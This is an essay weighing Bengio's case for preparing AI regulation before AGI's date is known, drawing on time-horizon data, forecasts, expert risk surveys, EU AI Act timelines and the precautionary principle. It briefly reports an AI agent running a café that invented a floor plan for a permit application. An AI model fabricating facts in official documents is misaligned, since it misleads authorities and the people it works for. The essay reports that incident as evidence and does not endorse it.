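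In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both increases are tenfold. This makes the early growth in time horizons less impressive, but not the growth since March 2025, which began above 30 minutes.

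In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that also applies to the new tasks, the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. But if horizons double every 3.6 months, an error of that size moves the date of any milestone by only about four months. A bias in who attempted the hardest tasks could still affect the doubling time, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for it.

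The larger doubt is about what the tasks represent. They are self-contained and well specified, and METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire with little background could do in two hours (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Wiblin suggests that someone who already knew the software might need as little as a tenth of the time. A model also fails half the time on tasks at its horizon. By METR's rule of thumb, it always completes about a third of these tasks, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest.

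AI can go far in fields where answers can be checked, such as mathematics. In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture about the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Wiblin reports that the model tried possible approaches until it succeeded with a technique from a distant branch of mathematics.

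LeCun can accept this result because he exempts mathematics from his claim that AI only replays old knowledge. The result is stronger evidence against the suggestion that current methods can't produce original ideas, though Wiblin would want to see flashes of insight, which are rare even among mathematicians.

### Work that is hard to check

AI does much worse at long, messy jobs where nobody can quickly tell whether a decision was right. Andon Labs put AI agents in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's agent hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it also invented a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no way to cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. On AA-Briefcase, a test built from month-long office projects, the best model fully completed about 3% of the tasks.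 Wiblin, who collected these results, says AI still fails at this kind of work, but less badly than it used to.

Newer results show the same weakness. METR asked models to design AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

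On 18 November, OpenAI published figures from its own research work in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Its agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models (Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). The first figure implies a half-success horizon of no more than a few hours, far below 27 hours. Part of the difference may come from whose working time is used to measure task length. If OpenAI's hours are those of researchers who know the code, and such people are up to ten times faster than METR's newcomers, the two results are not far apart.

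Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the discrepancy is much bigger. Extrapolating METR's chart to 1 September gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon for real work inside OpenAI, which would be about 12 minutes, and that the gap is widening. Critics have objected that some of the tasks may be impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI. Impossible tasks would especially lower a horizon measured at 80% success, since a model could never reach 80% if more than a fifth of the tasks had no solution.

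Even if Naam's number is right, it doesn't follow that AGI is decades away. The horizon would have to double between seven and eight times to grow from 12 minutes to a 40-hour week. That would take a little over two years at METR's rate, under eight years if it doubled once a year, and about fifteen if it doubled every two years. A week of reliable work is still less than AGI, so these figures don't predict when AGI will arrive. They show that the dispute is mainly about how fast AI is improving at messy work, and Wiblin points out that no existing test can compare that rate with progress on tidy tasks. Naam's number remains the best evidence for longer timelines, but a skeptic would need to show that improvement is very slow to conclude that AGI is several decades away.

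### Forecasts and what they predict

Forecasters disagree widely, partly because they are predicting different things. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They roughly mean an AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team working without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

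This forecast depends heavily on METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. That estimate was the main reason Lifland and colleagues moved their dates earlier. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and the public version of its report was heavily redacted. If a shortage of chips limits this speedup, as Wiblin suggests it might, the forecast dates will be too early.

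The most useful forecast for testing the objection comes from a more cautious group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and forecasters with strong records. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked when most of its members would agree that AGI exists. Its definition requires a system on the market that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to LEAP's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most members would agree before 2100. Assuming they did, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039.

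Multiplying the two probabilities gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039 (0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20). This is approximate because it combines the median answers to two questions, and the same people need not have given both. It may also be too low for AGI in Bengio's sense, which could exist before anyone sold it at that price or persuaded most of the panel. The experts answered before the autumn's results. They had also been cautious about the near term. Their median forecast for METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and a model reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

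A skeptic can fairly cite this panel as expecting AGI in about 2050, but its answers also imply roughly a one-in-five chance of AGI within 13 years.

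## Whether uncertainty about the date calls for precaution

A one-in-five chance of AGI by 2039 does not by itself oblige anyone to act in 2026. If people could prepare quickly once AGI came into view, premise 3 of the objection would still hold, and they could leave the problem alone for now. Bengio argues in the 2024 essay that they could not. His reasoning has four steps:

1. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, and it may be soon.
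2. Laws, regulatory bodies and treaties take many years to put in place, possibly decades.
3. If AGI arrives before they are ready, the loss could be as great as human extinction.
4. Preparation should therefore start before anyone knows the date.

The argument works only if there is a realistic chance that AGI will arrive within the years it takes to get such rules or reliable safety methods ready. It also has an unstated premise that people can do something useful now and that the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks. Most of the objections are to this premise.

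### How long rules take

The European Union's AI Act is a real case on which to test step 2. Its main dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, the law firm Cooley and the trade federation Leaseurope:

- April 2021: the European Commission proposes the act.
- 1 August 2024: the act enters into force.
- 27 July 2026: an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postpones the rules for "high-risk" systems, six days before they were due to apply.
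- 2 December 2027: the rules begin to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems.
- 2 August 2028: they begin to apply to high-risk systems built into other products.

The whole process will have taken more than seven years, four of them after the act became law. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for the postponement was that companies needed technical standards and guidelines before they could comply.

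The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems by how risky their use was. ChatGPT appeared while the Parliament and the member states' governments were still negotiating, and the final act has a chapter on general-purpose models that the proposal lacked. A skeptic can fairly object that the Commission started too early and overlooked the technology that turned out to matter most. But because a draft already existed, the negotiators could add a chapter to it instead of starting a new law in 2023.

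Governments sometimes move much faster. The amending law took about eight months from proposal to publication, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes how the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models on 12 June 2026. Neither case helps the skeptic much. The amending law postponed a duty, which is easier than creating one. The US government acted after Anthropic had released the models, and it could act quickly because earlier governments had already created the export-control powers it used.

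Treaties are harder. Bengio thinks they need a common interest and a way to verify compliance, which he admits is a particular problem with software because it is easy to change and hide. He suggests building controls into the advanced chips that AGI training would require, since only a few companies make them. Safety methods have no timetable. In the FAQ, Bengio says more than a decade of research on making AI do what people intend has produced little that is reassuring.

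### What doubt about the date does to the risk

The FAQ's formula gives a rough idea of how much the date matters. Its terms are the chances of affordable superhuman AI within ten years, P(A), of someone giving it a catastrophic goal, P(B), or making it dangerously misaligned, P(C), and of defences holding, P(D). With illustrative values of 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, the risk is:

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)) = 0.5 × [1 − 0.8 × 0.7] × 0.2 = 0.5 × 0.44 × 0.2 = 4.4%

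A skeptic who sets P(A) at 0.05 and accepts the other values gets a risk of 0.44%, or about 1 in 230. Doubt about timing reduces this risk proportionally, but not to zero.

Few skeptics can be sure that their estimate of 0.05 is correct, and Bengio recommends averaging over the values that might be right. Someone who is 90% confident in 0.05 but gives a 10% chance that 0.5 is the better figure should use 0.095. This nearly doubles the risk, to 0.84%, and more than half of that comes from the possibility that the skeptic is wrong.

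The formula covers only ten years. If the same skeptic thinks P(A) will reach 0.5 over thirty years, the thirty-year risk is 4.4% again, provided nothing else changes. Something probably would change, because thirty years is enough time to improve the defences. But all four probabilities assume no relevant change in regulation, so the result is the risk if governments do nothing. A government also needs to know how much a particular measure would reduce that risk.

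Bengio estimates that restricting access to such systems by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the risk by almost as much. This is right if everyone with access is equally likely to cause a disaster, independently of everyone else. In the example, the middle factor would then fall from 0.44 to about 0.0006, a 760-fold reduction. The estimate is much too optimistic if the danger comes from how developers train the system, because then even a single careful user might lose control of it.

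### Regulating jets before anyone has built one

Yann LeCun told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that regulating AI then would be like regulating jet airliners before they were invented, according to Gizmodo's *Meta’s Chief AI Guy Says Don’t Regulate Us*. He said AI could not yet match a cat's ability to learn. He also accused people calling for regulation of wanting "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety", meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors.

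The analogy is partly right. Nobody in the 1920s could have written a rule against the metal fatigue that destroyed two Comets, the first jet airliners, in 1954. But the United States passed a law in 1926 under which officials licensed pilots, certified aircraft and investigated crashes. When jets arrived, regulators already had inspectors and procedures, and could add rules for jets as they learned more.

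In the FAQ, Bengio lists measures that suit any dangerous technology: monitoring, tests of what a system can do, licensing, reporting requirements and audits. He adds that people proposed controls on atomic power in the 1910s, decades before anyone built a reactor or a bomb. In the essay, he recommends laws that set out principles and let the regulator adapt to new risks, and gives the US aviation regulator as an example.

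These measures are less general than they sound, because an inspector has to know what to test for and a licence needs a standard that applicants can meet or fail. Bengio acknowledges the difficulty by citing the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can steer a technology while it is new but don't yet know what it will do, and find it hard to change once they know. It seems sensible to set up the regulator and its reporting rules early and leave detailed technical limits until later. Licensing is the measure most open to LeCun's charge of regulatory capture, since a large company can afford the paperwork more easily than a small one.

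Lawmakers who act early can also write bad rules, and detailed duties can be hard to fix later. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, faults the AI Act for overregulation and for demanding too much of high-risk systems. On this view, the 2026 amendments were mostly cosmetic and only gained time.

### Pascal's wager and the 5% figure

The philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice. Critics say arguments about AI catastrophe are flawed in the same way, because if the imagined loss is big enough, even a tiny probability seems to justify any sacrifice.

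Bengio bases his reply on the survey in which AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5%. He adds that the losses need not be infinite, because AI could do unacceptable harm well short of extinction.

The figure is accurate, but the date he gives, December 2023, is slightly off. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues) dates the survey to October 2023. The survey reached 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In the preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported that 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

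Grace and colleagues asked a different group of 661 researchers how likely the same outcome was to result from people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10%, higher than the first group's. The two medians are inconsistent, because losing control is only one way AI advances could cause the outcome, so it cannot be more probable than all the ways combined. Only 15% of the researchers the team contacted took part, although Sandkühler and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates.

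Answers also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median attendee at a public event at Harvard answered between 40% and 60% to nearly the same question. People worried about AI were probably more likely to attend.

The most useful recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the LEAP panel. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. It specified two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were:

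| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These experts thought a catastrophe would be much less likely if progress were slow, but they still gave it a 2% chance this century. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because governments and society have less time to adapt.

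The estimates are much higher for smaller disasters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk. They gave each of 18 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if nothing changed. "Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion. Such losses are far smaller than extinction, but they are large enough for Bengio's argument, which doesn't require infinite losses.

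If any of these estimates is roughly right, the comparison with Pascal fails. Even the forecasting specialists' much lower median of 0.38% is about 1 in 260, and people buy insurance against less likely events. A critic who makes the comparison therefore has to argue that none of the estimates is roughly right.

### Whether the numbers can guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic with past cases or with a reliable theory. Insurers, for example, have records of millions of drivers. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to work out how often large ones occur. Narayanan and Kapoor say that human extinction from AI has no comparable past cases and no such theory, so forecasters have only personal judgment.

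A forecaster's good track record doesn't solve the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. With a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the second is worse. Someone who habitually says 1% when the truth is one in a million could therefore have an excellent record. The research organization Epoch AI examined a group whose median forecasts of AI research benchmarks for 2025 were mostly accurate. Three-quarters of the group's members gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, but their success with benchmarks is no evidence that they are right about extinction.

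Bengio agrees that nobody has a quantitative model of AI's future and that expert polls alone are not enough to drive policy. But he trusts the polls "to some extent", much as people trust economists' long-term predictions, because experts' intuitions draw on real knowledge. He gives more weight to reasoning that needs no exact number, such as asking what would happen if a superintelligent system had a dangerous goal.

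Comparing AI polls to economists' forecasts makes the polls look better than they are, because economists can check their old predictions against what happened. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a government cannot use a 5% median to decide how much to spend, but an unreliable estimate does not show that the probability is low. In the FAQ, Bengio distinguishes "unlikely" from "uncertain" and says that people should investigate a scenario when it is plausible but its details are unclear. Narayanan and Kapoor also assert that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but they have no past cases to support that prediction either.

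### Precaution and expected cost

Bengio writes that rational people facing such uncertainty should follow "scientific decision theory, which leads to the precautionary principle". The step from decision theory to precaution is weak. Under standard decision theory, people multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. The precautionary principle is a different rule, and it has a weak and a strong version.

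The weak version of the precautionary principle is only that uncertainty is no excuse for delay. The 1992 Rio Declaration, the best-known statement of the principle, applies it only to "cost-effective measures". The weak version fits decision theory well, because even a 1% risk of harm matters to a decision, but it doesn't determine which measures are worth taking.

The strong version of the precautionary principle forbids a risky activity until someone shows that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this can forbid every option, because precautions create risks too. It could prohibit banning AGI as well as building it, since a halt to AI development could delay cures for diseases, and the skeptic in Bengio's FAQ fears a government that watches everyone in order to prevent an AI disaster.

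Bengio's essay says that a perfectly coordinated world could apply a strong version of the precautionary principle by avoiding every experiment with a non-trivial risk of creating uncontrolled AGI. But when he replies to people who want to speed AI up, he says that a rational decision has to weigh pros and cons, and that it may be worth finding a cure for cancer "a bit later".

A made-up example shows where the rules part. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units. With the two risks calculated earlier, 4.4% and 0.44%, the expected loss is 44 units or 4.4 units. The costs and effects of the measures are invented:

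| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Expected benefit, P(A) = 0.5 | Expected benefit, P(A) = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 0.1 | 10% | 4.4 | 0.44 |
| Monitoring and audits | 0.5 | 20% | 8.8 | 0.88 |
| Long pause in development | 10 | 50% | 22 | 2.2 |

Someone who weighs expected costs and benefits would approve all three measures if P(A) is 0.5, and would reject only the pause if it is 0.05. Under the weak precautionary principle, uncertainty about the date is not enough reason to reject any of the measures, but they may still not be worth adopting. The strong version requires a pause at either probability, unless the pause is itself dangerous enough to be forbidden. Different invented costs would change the probability needed to justify each measure, but the case for the most expensive measures would still depend most on when AGI is likely to arrive.

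Decision theory offers a better argument for strong precaution. When people cannot assign probabilities, some theorists advise choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein accepts a limited version of this rule for catastrophes, as long as regulators also consider what the precautions cost. Bengio could use the rule to answer Narayanan and Kapoor, since it doesn't require the probabilities they dispute. But he would then have to show that the worst result of a pause is less bad than the worst result of continuing, and he could no longer rely on the 5% figure.

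### When waiting is the better choice

Waiting makes sense when new information is likely to change the decision, when it will come early enough to use, and when acting now would be expensive or hard to undo. The second condition is the hardest to meet. If the next major law takes seven years, as the AI Act will have, a government that starts in 2032 will finish in 2039, and AGI may arrive before then.

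*Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?*, published in July 2025 by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argues that there is "plenty of time" and that limited resources should go mainly to more urgent harms from AI. It bases this on the claim that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. Sixteen months later, OpenAI's agents were finishing nearly half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks. The main evidence for "plenty of time" held for much less time than it takes to pass a law, though this doesn't prove that time has run out. The article does support continued research on making AI follow its developers' intentions, so it differs from Bengio mainly over priorities.

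Some forecasters expect smaller disasters to prompt governments to act before a much larger one happens. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050 and, if it happened, a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. Together these estimates imply about a 31% chance by 2035, so a government that waits for such a warning will probably still be waiting then.

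The case for waiting is stronger for a pause and for detailed technical rules, which go out of date quickly. A pause would be very expensive, and whether it is worthwhile depends on facts about AI's progress that will be clearer in a few years. But a government can't just decide on one at the last moment. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), halting the race would require coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. They would need ways to track chips and check one another's compliance, which take years to develop but cost far less than a pause. Governments could begin that work now without deciding whether they will ever use it.

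The researchers in the 2023 survey were similarly divided. Grace and colleagues found that 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. When asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower, 27% the current speed and 38% faster.
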